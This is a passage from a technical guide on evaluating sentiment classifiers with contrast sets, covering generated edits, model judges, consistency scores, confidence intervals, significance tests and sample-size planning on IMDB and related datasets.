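Most studies report a flip rate, but the term has two meanings. For Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, it is the share of edits that change a particular classifier's prediction:

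*FR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]*

Here *N* is the number of reviews, and the bracket is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure as the share of edits whose new label differs from the original's gold label. The new label is assigned by either a person or another model, called the judge.

The first kind is useful for explaining a classifier's decisions, but it is the wrong way to select items for a sensitivity test. It counts an edit as a failure if the edit reverses the review's verdict but the classifier's prediction doesn't change. Dropping those edits would remove the cases the test is meant to find.

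Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. In the running example, the valid edits C and D are each 5 words from the original (ignoring punctuation). The incoherent version A, which only changes "superb" to "dreadful", has a distance of 1. A program that minimises distance will therefore select A unless something else rules it out.

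Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it:

*PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁))*

The *n* words or word pieces of the text are *z₁* to *zₙ*. A perplexity of 40 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely words. Predictable text can still be a poor edit. When Howard and colleagues generated text without the required phrases, perplexity fell to 4.6, compared with 19.3 for the crowd revisions, but the edit distance was 97 instead of 20.

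Diversity is the edit distance between two edited versions of the same review. It rises with the amount of rewriting, so a high value may only mean that the editor replaced most of the text.

### Results on IMDB

CEval applies these measures to the 488 IMDB test reviews that both crowd workers and experts had edited. Nguyen and colleagues compared the human edits with those of four programs. MiCE searches for an edit that changes the classifier's prediction, and GBDA is an adversarial attack that uses the classifier's gradients. CREST, by Treviso and colleagues, uses one network to pick out important words and another to replace them. Llama 2 received a simple instruction with one example. The classifier was a BERT model with 89% accuracy. GPT-3.5 graded the edits' grammar, cohesion and fluency from 1 to 5.

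| Editor | Flip rate | Tokens changed | Perplexity | Diversity | Average text grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62.1 | 48.4 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 84.1 | 47.6 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 44.7 | 86.6 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 73.9 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 81% | 29.3 | 56.2 | 38.7 | 2.96 |
| Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 52.4 | 38.7 | 2.93 |

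MiCE and GBDA have the highest flip rates because both had access to BERT while they edited. The human editors didn't, and people had checked their edits for validity, so most of the 15% to 19% that failed to flip BERT's prediction are probably BERT's mistakes. Nobody checked whether Llama 2's edits had reversed the review's sentiment, so the 30% that failed to flip the prediction may include bad edits as well as BERT's mistakes.

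Llama 2 also changed about three times as many tokens as the crowd workers did. Its text got the best grades and the lowest perplexity, but these may not be advantages in a contrast set. If a model tidies the reviewer's clumsy sentences while changing the verdict, it introduces a second difference between the two versions, which a human editor who changes only the verdict avoids. Nguyen and colleagues also suspect that models grading text may favour text written by models. Mistral 7B ranked the editors much as GPT-3.5 did, but it graded the grammar of the human edits at about 4.8, compared with 2.9 from GPT-3.5, so the grades mean little on their own.

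Across the six editors, diversity and distance had a correlation of 0.93. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and raising Llama 2's from 0.2 to 1.0 more than doubled the diversity of its edits without changing the flip rate much. A tester can easily get several edits of each review, but the same difficult kinds of edit may be missing from all of them.

### How far model judges agree with people

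A judge model is much cheaper than human readers, but the flip rate then depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues tested this on SST-2 film sentences and two other datasets. Five Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models wrote the edits, using FIZLE or a similar method called FLARE, and 15 models acted as judges. The researchers also recruited 90 native English speakers, and at least two of them labelled each of 45 edits for every combination of model, method and dataset.

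Seven judges labelled each set of 45 FLARE edits of SST-2 sentences. The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates among the judges.

| Model that wrote the edits | People | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67% | 79% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51% | 78% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 71% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62% | 76% | 91% |

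The measured flip rate, the share of edits that change the label, varies by 11 to 16 points depending on the judge, and nearly every judge gives a higher rate than people do. The gap was widest for FIZLE edits by Llama 3 70B, where the flip rate was 42% when people judged a sample and 86% when the model judged all of its own edits. Across all three datasets, even the best judges differed from people by 23 points on average.

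The human figures also need caution. Readers had to choose "positive" or "negative", so someone choosing at random would report a flip rate of 50%, and several of the human rates are close to that. Readers agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.55. In the natural language inference data, people reported that all 450 edits had changed the label, which is hard to believe of edits from five different models. Some of the gap may therefore come from careless reading. Each human rate also has a margin of error of about 14 points because it is based on 45 sentences.

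Wang and colleagues recommend a judge that comes from a different model family and has not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Such judges came closest to the human rate about twice as often as they came furthest from it. Fine-tuned judges from a different family came furthest from the human rate more often than they came closest, though they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the study compares overall rates, not individual labels. On the film sentences, Mistral Large came closest to the readers' flip rate in most of the ten combinations, yet it was one of the less accurate models on ordinary SST-2 sentences. A judge that makes random mistakes will have a flip rate nearer to 50%, which is closer to the readers' rate even if the judge and the readers disagree on individual sentences. Before using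 a judge, a tester should compare its labels with people's on each edit.

### Models that judge their own edits

The same model can also write the edits and classify the edited reviews. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Each model classified a film review, edited it to get the opposite label, and then classified the edited version. Instead of the IMDB reviews of Maas and colleagues, the researchers used an older collection in which people had marked the passages that justify each label.

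They tried three prompts. The first simply asked for a minimal edit. The second kept the classification and the edit in one conversation, and the third had the model list the decisive words before changing them. The flip rates for seven of the models were:

| Model | Direct request | One conversation | Decisive words first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
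| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.0% | 93.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% |

Across both tasks in the study, film reviews and natural language inference, each doubling of a model's size added about 12 points to the flip rate. Larger models also made more of their changes inside the passages that people had marked. The largest Qwen model made about 59% of its changes there, averaged over the three prompts. Many of the other 41% were probably unnecessary, although people may not have marked every relevant passage.

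The quality measures conflict on the third prompt. With Qwen2.5 32B, listing the words first raised the share of changes inside marked passages from 43% to 60% and closeness from 0.74 to 0.90, where closeness is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. But the flip rate fell by almost ten points, so a tester who chose prompts by closeness alone would have picked the one with more failed edits.

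These flip rates measure whether a model's labels match the intended labels of its own edits. A model that misreads sarcasm as praise may add a sarcastic sentence to a review to make it positive and then label the result "positive". A low rate is ambiguous too, since a model that always outputs the same label has a flip rate of zero however good its edits are. The earlier conversation can also affect the label, so *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports validity both with and without the earlier steps in the model's input. For filtering, only the run without them is fair, because the instruction to reverse the label reveals the expected answer.

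The results weaken Gardner and colleagues' objection but don't remove it. Models from 2024 can apparently reverse most film reviews by their own standard, and current ones probably do better. But filtering can't add edits that a model never writes. If a model always replaces "superb" with "dreadful" and never writes a sarcastic version, the contrast set won't test sarcasm, where many classifiers are likely to be weakest.

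### Three faulty edits of the running example

The original review praises the cast, includes the line "I would watch it again" and ends with "8/10". A language model asked to make the review negative might produce any of these invented versions.

| Fault | Edited review |
| --- | --- |
| One of two opinions reversed | The plot is thin and the horror scenes drag, but the cast is superb and I would never watch it again. 3/10. |
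| Whole review rewritten | This film is a complete waste of time. The story goes nowhere, the acting is wooden and I regret buying a ticket. 2/10. |
| Machine style | While the plot is thin and the horror scenes drag, the cast ultimately fails to elevate the material, resulting in a disappointing experience that I would not revisit. 3/10. |

In the first version, "but" still introduces the praise, and the refusal to watch the film again comes without a reason, so some readers will call the review negative and others mixed. Generated edits commonly leave conflicting sentiment like this. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) reports that its own program often changed one or two sentiment words in an IMDB review while the rest still supported the old label. In the shortest CEval example, MiCE and CREST both left the phrase "screwed up" in a review they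 had made positive. A classifier that keeps its old prediction for such a text may be right.

The second version is clearly negative, but it is effectively a new review. It no longer mentions the genre, the superb cast or the dragging scenes, and all its opinion words are negative. A bag-of-words model will probably classify it correctly, although it would fail on edit D, which keeps "superb". A limit on edit distance catches most rewrites if it is adjusted for the review's length.

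The third version reverses the verdict and keeps most of the content, but it also changes the style. Few people who type "8/10" would write "fails to elevate the material", and a classifier may get the review wrong because the style is unfamiliar. If the tester has edited only positive reviews, the style also reveals the label, since every machine-written text in the set is negative. Editing equal numbers of positive and negative reviews prevents this. To measure the effect of style, the tester can have the same model rewrite each review without changing its verdict, so that errors on the rewrites can't come from a missed reversal.

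### A procedure for generated edits

1. **Generate with one model family.** Give the model the same rules as a human editor and ask for a particular phenomenon, such as a deciding clause or sarcasm, so that it doesn't always swap opinion words. Keep the prompt, the model version and the temperature on record.
2. **Remove obvious failures by program.** These include empty or cut-off texts, unchanged reviews, leftover ratings and edits above the distance limit.
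3. **Filter with a different family.** The filter should be a model that is not under test and that nobody has fine-tuned on IMDB. It labels each edited review in a new conversation, without the original or the intended label.
4. **Have people check every edit that counts towards a headline figure.** They follow the blind procedure for hand-written edits. Checking only a sample would leave wrong labels in the rest.
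5. **Report the rejection rate.** Give it for each step and each phenomenon.
6. **Don't test the generator on its own edits.** The safest course is to leave its whole family out of the comparison, and the filter's family too.

If the filter in step 3 is too strict, it can make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose the classifier under test gets 85 of 100 valid edits right, and the filter discards 12 of the 100, including 10 that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is then right on 83 of the remaining 88, so its accuracy appears to be 94% instead of 85%. To guard against this, readers should also label a random sample of the rejected edits. If many are valid, the tester should send all the rejected edits to the readers and use the filter only to decide which ones they read first.

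Suppose a model edits 600 reviews, the program removes 40, the filter removes 80 and readers reject another 90. That leaves 390 edits, so the rejection rate is 35%. If the rate is 15% for plain opinion words and 70% for sarcasm, the finished set will contain little sarcasm, and people will have to write the missing edits by hand.

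## Scoring the tests and measuring uncertainty

Once readers have confirmed the labels of the edited reviews, the tester can run the classifier on each contrast pair and count how often it is right on both reviews, only the original, only the edit, or neither. Every score for a contrast set can be calculated from these four counts, so the tester should publish them.

### The formulas

Let *N* be the number of pairs. Pair *i* has an original review *xᵢ* with gold label *yᵢ* and an edited review *xᵢ′* with correct label *yᵢ′*. The expression 1[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

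| Score | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy on originals | *a = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]* |
| Accuracy on edits | *b = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]* |
| Gap | *a − b* |
| Contrast consistency | *c = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]* |
| Failure rate of an invariance test | *r = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]* |

The failure rate applies to label-preserving edits. Unlike an attack success rate, it covers all the reviews, including those the classifier got wrong before the edit.

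With two labels, a changed prediction after a label-preserving edit means that the classifier is right on only one of the two texts. The failure rate is therefore *a + b − 2c*, where *a* and *b* are the classifier's accuracies on the original and edited texts, and *c* is the share of reviews that it gets right both times. The same formula gives the failure rate of the sensitivity test, because an unchanged prediction on a contrast pair also means that the classifier is right on only one text.

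### Why accuracy is not enough

A classifier that guesses between positive and negative at random is right half the time. It gets both reviews in a contrast pair right a quarter of the time, so its consistency is 25%. A classifier that uses only the genre also has 50% accuracy over all the texts, but its consistency is 0%. The edit changes the sentiment but not the genre, so the classifier gives both reviews the same label and always gets one wrong. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish random guessing from complete reliance on this spurious cue.

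These reference points hold only for pairs. Some of the other datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited have several edits per original, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, averages almost five. Random guessing would get an original and all five of its edits right less than 2% of the time, so a consistency of 59% on BoolQ isn't comparable with 59% on IMDB.

The two accuracies do limit what the consistency can be. The four possible outcomes make up these shares of the pairs:

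| | Edit right | Edit wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original right | *c* | *a − c* |
| Original wrong | *b − c* | *1 − a − b + c* |

No share can be negative. The cells for "only the original" and "only the edit" require *c* to be no larger than *a* or *b*, and the cell for "neither" requires it to be at least *a + b − 1*. Therefore

*max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)*

For example, the SVM of Kaushik and colleagues got 80.0% of the originals and 51.0% of the crowd revisions right, so its consistency could be anywhere from 31% to 51%. If the two accuracies add up to at least 100%, the width of the range is 100% minus the higher accuracy. For a classifier that gets 95% of the originals right, the range is at most 5 points wide, so consistency adds much less information about a strong classifier than about a weak one.

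The bounds also matter when comparing consistency with accuracy on the originals. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for Flan-T5-11B, an instruction-trained language model, and took the difference as evidence that contrast sets still expose weaknesses. Part of that difference comes from how consistency is defined. A classifier that is right on 90% of the originals and 90% of the edits is equally accurate on both, but if its errors are independent, its consistency is only 81%. It is fairer to compare accuracy on the originals with accuracy on the edits and report consistency beside them.

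The same bounds can reveal errors in published results. Gardner and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the IMDB originals and 84.2% on the expert edits, with a consistency of 77.8% over 488 pairs. For those accuracies, the formula gives a minimum consistency of 78.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because the lowest accuracies that round to the published ones, 93.75% and 84.15%, still give a minimum of 77.9%, and any figure that rounds to 77.8% is below 77.85%.

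The three figures therefore can't all come from one run on the same 488 pairs. The discrepancy is tiny, but reconstructing the four counts gives −1 pairs in which BERT was wrong on both reviews. This conclusion comes from arithmetic on the published percentages, not from a statement by Gardner and colleagues, and the arithmetic doesn't show the cause.

### Intervals for a single score

A different sample of reviews would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection, and estimates how far the score might be from the classifier's accuracy on that whole collection. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* items, the standard error is

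*SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For BERT's 84.2% on 488 edits, the standard error is 1.65 points and the interval is about 3.2 points either way, from 81.0% to 87.4%.

This formula relies on an approximation that fails for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. Suppose a contrast set contains 20 sarcastic edits and the classifier gets them all right. The standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't show that the classifier is always right on such edits. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated test results with a known true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often.

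They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*, with *z* = 1.96

For the 20 sarcastic edits, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For BERT's 84.2%, it runs from 80.7% to 87.2%, almost the same as the earlier interval. The choice of interval therefore matters little for the main score but a lot for scores on single phenomena and for low failure rates.

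The gap needs its own formula because both accuracies come from the same pairs. If the classifier is right only on the original in *n₁* pairs and only on the edit in *n₂* pairs, the standard error of the gap is

*SE = √(n₁ + n₂ − (n₁ − n₂)²/N) / N*

Gupta and colleagues use a simpler rule when they test classifiers on texts from a different source, attributing a drop of up to 3 points to randomness. This fixed allowance is too small for a test with 100 pairs and far too large for one with 10,000.

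Invariance tests often include several edited versions of each review, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the tester makes five versions of 500 reviews, each with different random typos, and 50 of the 2,500 predictions change. The failure rate is 2.0%, and the ordinary formula gives a margin of 0.5 points. If six reviews fail in all five versions, four fail in two, and twelve fail in one, then just six reviews account for 30 of the 50 failures. Another sample might have contained three such reviews or nine, so the 0.5-point margin is too narrow.

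Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which add up each review's deviations from the average before squaring them:

*SE = (1/n) √(Σ (sum of deviations within a review)²)*

Here *n* is 2,500 and the margin doubles to 1.0 point. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Another remedy is to repeatedly draw whole reviews at random, with all their versions, and see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrased questions, since the paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

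All these intervals cover only the uncertainty from the random sampling of reviews, not wrong gold labels or the habits of the people who wrote the edits.

### Comparing two classifiers

Most testers want to know which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose both run on the same 488 pairs, and classifier A is consistent on 392 (80.3%) and classifier B on 374 (76.6%).

| | B consistent | B not consistent |
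| --- | --- | --- |
| A consistent | 352 | 40 |
| A not consistent | 22 | 74 |

The 352 pairs that both get right and the 74 that both fail give no reason to prefer either classifier. Only the other 62 do. If A and B were equally good, each of those 62 pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, so about 31 should go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

*χ² = (n_A − n_B)² / (n_A + n_B) = (40 − 22)² / 62 = 5.2*

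Two equally good classifiers would produce a value this high about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02), so the difference is unlikely to be luck. An exact calculation that treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss gives about 3% and is the better choice when the classifiers disagree on only a few pairs.

An unpaired test doesn't detect the difference (*z* = 1.4, *p* ≈ 0.16) because it treats the two percentages as if they came from different reviews. It therefore allows for the chance that A got an easier set, which is impossible here because A and B were scored on the same reviews. The formula for the gap also works for the difference between A and B, with 40 and 22 as the two counts. The difference is 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.8.

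Papers often publish only percentages, without the counts that McNemar's test needs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models, measured on the same items, is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. With 488 pairs and a consistency of 80%, a difference therefore needs to be about 3.5 percentage points to be convincing. Wang's examples are mostly programming and mathematics tests, so the rule is only a rough guide for film reviews.

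Testing many classifiers raises the risk of finding a difference that is only due to chance. Comparing four classifiers in pairs takes six tests, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The difference between A and B would no longer count as significant, unless the tester had named it beforehand as the one comparison of interest. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can run all of these calculations from the individual predictions. Its methods are all decades old, according to its documentation paper.

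### Training the same classifier again

McNemar's test compares two trained models, A and B. If both are RoBERTa models trained in different ways, the tester usually wants to compare the training methods, but a second model trained the same way as A might do better or worse than A. The random seed determines some of the starting weights and the order of the training reviews. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), earlier work found that these two factors contribute about equally to the variation between models trained the same way.

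Ordinary test scores hardly reveal this variation. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, RoBERTa and other models ten times each on natural language inference. The ten copies of each model scored almost the same on standard test sets. But the best and worst copies of a model differed by 10 points on a specialised set about numbers, and by 4 points on HANS, which tests for shortcuts based on shared words.

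They explain this by splitting the variance of the accuracy into two parts:

*Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) (Σ Var(sᵢ) + Σ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ))*

Here *sᵢ* is 1 if a copy gets item *i* right and 0 if not, and the second sum covers all pairs of different items. The first part comes from predictions that vary individually, and the second from predictions that change together. The second part was much larger on the unstable sets. For example, if 60 edits all have the form "although the cast is superb, I would not watch it again", one copy may learn to handle the construction and get nearly all of them right, while another gets nearly all of them wrong.

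Zhou and colleagues didn't test IMDB. Handwritten edits of 488 different reviews have less in common than sentences built from a template, so the overall IMDB score is probably steadier than the least stable scores they found. There is more reason to doubt scores for a single phenomenon. They also found that, during training, accuracy on the standard sets poorly predicted accuracy on the specialised ones. Choosing the copy of the model with the best ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't reliably select a robust one, and selecting by contrast score instead would mean using the test set to choose the model.

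A reasonable minimum is to test five copies of each classifier and report their average, lowest and highest scores. To compare two training methods, the tester can average each pair's result over the copies trained with each method, then calculate the difference between the methods for each pair. A quick check is to see whether all five copies from one method beat all five from the other. If the methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 2 in 252, or 0.8%. This check applies only to the reviews in the test, so the tester still needs the interval.

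### Prompt wording and repeated answers

A prompted language model's score depends on how the instruction is worded. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) includes some prompts that name the allowed labels ("negative; positive") and others that only start a sentence for the model to finish, such as "Based on the review, my overall sentiment impression is". The model can answer the second kind with words like "mixed" or "lukewarm", which the tester's program must convert to a label. A low score may result more from that conversion than from the model misunderstanding the review.

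It is safer to prepare about five wordings of the instruction in advance, each naming the two labels and asking for nothing else. The original and edited reviews in each pair must get the same wording, since otherwise a change in the instruction could change the prediction. The tester then calculates consistency for each wording and reports the average and the range. Reporting only the best result would overstate the model's consistency. Replies that fit neither label count as wrong, and the tester should report how many there were.

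Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop a hosted model's answers from varying, unless the model will run that way in practice. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time on one review and 40% on another, temperature zero may make it always right on the first and always wrong on the second. This removes the variation in answers to each review but increases the variation between reviews, so the score does not become more precise.

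Miller instead recommends asking the model several times and averaging the results, or using its probabilities for the two labels if the provider reveals them. In an example where items range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per item cut the variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

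Pairing and averaging work well together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Only pairing helps with a fine-tuned classifier, because it gives the same answer each time it is run on the same review.

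### How many pairs to collect

The size of the test set should depend on the smallest difference that would matter. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes how to calculate this size before collecting any data. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

Card and colleagues give an example in which a new model is 2 points better than an old one and the two have the same outcome on 90% of the items. So only the new model is right on 6% of the items, and only the old one on 4%. They simulated many tests with these percentages and ran McNemar's test on each. With 500 items, the power was about 25%, so about three in four such tests would miss the difference. With 2,000 items, the power was nearly 80%.

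Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. With 500 items, a true 2-point difference is significant only when chance makes it look larger, so the significant differences in the simulation averaged nearly 4 points. Classifier A's 3.7-point advantage was barely significant, so it may well be an overestimate too.

A formula from Miller gives similar answers without simulation. For two classifiers that disagree on a share *d* of the pairs and truly differ by *δ*, the number of pairs needed for 80% power at the usual 5% threshold is roughly

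*n ≈ 7.85 (d − δ²) / δ²*

| True difference in consistency | Pairs needed if they disagree on 10% | Pairs needed if they disagree on 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 |
| 4 points | 480 | 970 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |

"Disagree" here means that exactly one of the two classifiers is consistent on the pair. With the 488 test pairs in the published IMDB sets, testers can reliably detect differences in consistency of about 4 to 6 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take at least four times as many edits, or about 230 hours of writing and checking at seven minutes per edit. Most testers won't be able to rank classifiers that close together.

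The tester can estimate *d* by running both classifiers on a small pilot set, such as the 245 validation pairs of Kaushik and colleagues. This worked well for Card and colleagues on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, where the agreement between models on the validation data closely matched that on the test data. They warn against using the observed difference to calculate power after the test, because if that difference is inflated, the test will look more powerful than it was.

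Small tests are a common problem in sentiment analysis. SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences, and Card and colleagues estimated that it could reliably detect an improvement of about 1 point over the best model of the time. The papers that claimed a new record on SST-2 reported an average improvement of 0.57 points.

### The results table

Miller recommends reporting the number of items and the standard error beside every score. A robustness test needs more, because readers also have to judge the edits. The following tables describe an invented classifier, and the first covers how the tester built the test.

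| Information | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Classifier | RoBERTa, trained five times on 20,000 IMDB reviews, none of them in the test |
| Originals | 600 drawn, 500 kept after two readers checked the labels |
| Length | Limit of 512 tokens; every original and edit fits |
| Contrast edits | 500 written by three editors without access to the classifier |
| Edits that blind readers rejected | 50 of 500, including 22 of the 82 with a deciding clause |
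| Labels that readers confirmed in samples of 100 | Unedited reviews 98, typos 97, added sentences 98 |
| Main result | First training seed, chosen in advance |

The second table gives the scores. On the 450 remaining contrast pairs, the main copy was right on both reviews in 369, only on the original in 54, only on the edit in 18 and on neither in 9. Given the accuracies on the originals and the edits, consistency must be between 80% and 86%, so the reported 82.0% is possible. The intervals cover uncertainty from the choice of reviews, and the one for typos accounts for each review appearing five times. The last column shows how much the scores vary between the five trained copies. The tester should also release the prediction for every review, so that others can run McNemar's test against their own classifiers.

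| Score | Count | Result | 95% interval | Range over five seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on originals | 423 of 450 | 94.0% | 91.4% to 95.8% | 93.1% to 94.4% |
| Accuracy on edits | 387 of 450 | 86.0% | 82.5% to 88.9% | 83.3% to 87.1% |
| Gap | 36 of 450 | 8.0 points | 4.4 to 11.6 | 6.7 to 10.0 |
| Contrast consistency | 369 of 450 | 82.0% | 78.2% to 85.3% | 78.7% to 83.1% |
| Consistency, opinion words | 216 of 240 | 90.0% | 85.6% to 93.2% | 87.9% to 90.8% |
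| Consistency, deciding clause | 39 of 60 | 65.0% | 52.4% to 75.8% | 53.3% to 71.7% |
| Failure rate, typos in 5% of words | 50 of 2,500 | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.0% | 1.5% to 2.6% |
| Failure rate, added neutral sentence | 15 of 500 | 3.0% | 1.8% to 4.9% | 2.4% to 3.8% |
| Failure rate, control (doubled space) | 1 of 500 | 0.2% | 0.0% to 1.1% | 0.0% to 0.4% |

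## What the scores show and what they do not

A results table shows how often a classifier was right, but not why it failed on a particular edit or whether one that passed would also pass on other edits and reviews. The large rise in published IMDB scores since 2020 shows how easily these questions get mixed up.

### Scores since BERT

Gardner and colleagues tested BERT on their expert edits and found it consistent on 77.8% of the IMDB pairs. They thought this was reasonably high, since consistency was between 8% and 59% on eight of their other nine datasets, though some of those had several edits per original.

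Gupta and colleagues later fine-tuned 19 models released after BERT, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on several datasets, including IMDB reviews and SST-2 sentences. For each edited set, they report the best score by any classifier that was at least 85% accurate on ordinary test texts. They also tested Mistral 7B, a general language model from 2023, with eight worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

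| Test set | Best fine-tuned classifier | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd-revised collection | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Expert pairs, edits only | 95.7% | 92.8% |
| Expert pairs, originals only | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| Expert pairs, both together | 99.6% (an error) | 93.7% |

The 99.6% for originals and edits combined can't be right. There are as many edits as originals, so even a classifier with the best score on each set would get only 97.7% overall. Mistral's figures are consistent, since 93.7% is the average of 92.8% and 94.5%. Someone most likely copied the 99.6% from the row for the originals.

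The 99.6% accuracy on the originals is possible, but it is a poor measure of skill because a classifier fine-tuned on IMDB's standard training reviews has already trained on these originals. The same table implies that this classifier was only about 95.3% accurate on ordinary test texts, which is consistent with its having trained on the originals.

The best score on the edits comes from a different classifier, whose ordinary accuracy was about 96.0%. That matches the largest T5 model after fine-tuning on SST-2, so this classifier may have been fine-tuned on single sentences. If so, its 95.7% on the edits is more impressive than it looks, because its fine-tuning didn't include the original reviews.

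The best scores belong to different classifiers, so they can't be combined to estimate consistency. Mistral's two scores imply a consistency between 87.3% and 92.8%, at least nine points above BERT's. Mistral's accuracy was 1.7 points lower on the edits than on the originals, while BERT's was 9.6 points lower.

Gupta and colleagues measured consistency directly for Flan-T5-11B, again with eight examples in the prompt. The model was far more consistent than BERT on IMDB, the only dataset where they didn't call its consistency low. However, its training data included the training sets of nearly all these tasks, so it may have trained on the IMDB originals with their labels. Asking it to reason step by step didn't raise its consistency on any dataset. Tülu 2, a newer model of about the same size, was less consistent on IMDB than Flan-T5-11B.

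The progress is mostly specific to sentiment. On BoolQ's edited questions, the best fine-tuned classifier scored 79.3%, about ten points below its ordinary accuracy, and Mistral scored 52.5%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned sentiment classifiers have largely solved edited test sets, and they warn against research that goes no further than these tests.

The IMDB contrast pairs are now part of larger test suites. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually called HELM, scores language models on accuracy, robustness, calibration and fairness across many tasks, and uses both perturbed IMDB reviews and the contrast pairs. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) turns the requirements of the EU's AI Act into tests and uses the pairs to assess "technical robustness and safety".

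COMPL-AI reports only accuracy for the IMDB pairs, not consistency. It also applies ten kinds of label-preserving edits, including typos, synonyms and lowercasing, to multiple-choice questions and averages the loss of accuracy over all ten kinds. A model that fails badly on one kind can therefore still get a good score.

Another weakness of its BoolQ test is that the prompt contains the original question and its correct answer, followed by the edited question. This would be particularly bad for the IMDB pairs. Every edit there reverses the label, so a model could classify every edited review correctly by outputting the opposite of the label in its prompt, without using the edited review.

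### What a failure shows

A classifier's mistake on an edited review shows that it doesn't follow the correct decision boundary near that review, but only if the label is right, the edit is valid and the classifier wasn't reacting to some by-product of the editing.

Blind readers should already have removed most wrong labels and invalid edits, but those that remain will be more common among the classifier's failures than among its successes. In the invented results table, the classifier got 63 of 450 edits wrong. A tester could mix these 63 with 63 edits that it got right and give all 126 to new readers. Suppose they reject nine of the failures and one of the successes. Then about one failure in seven is no evidence against the classifier, although only a few per cent of all the edits are faulty. The readers need both groups because they might judge more harshly if they knew that the classifier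 had failed on every text.

The problem is much worse for edits that an attack has selected. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether edits from five attacks had changed the correct label. For natural language inference, about 40% of the edits from three of the attacks had changed it, and the figure for BAE was higher. For news topics, the share was between 11% and 32%. These figures are rough because GPT-4 is wrong on an estimated 10% to 20% of such texts.

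Traces of editing are harder to rule out. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original reviews from crowd revisions, a task where guessing would be right half the time. BERT was right 77.3% of the time, naive Bayes 69.2% and an SVM 67.4%. The traces might include a sarcastic remark in brackets, or "great" where most reviewers would have written something more specific.

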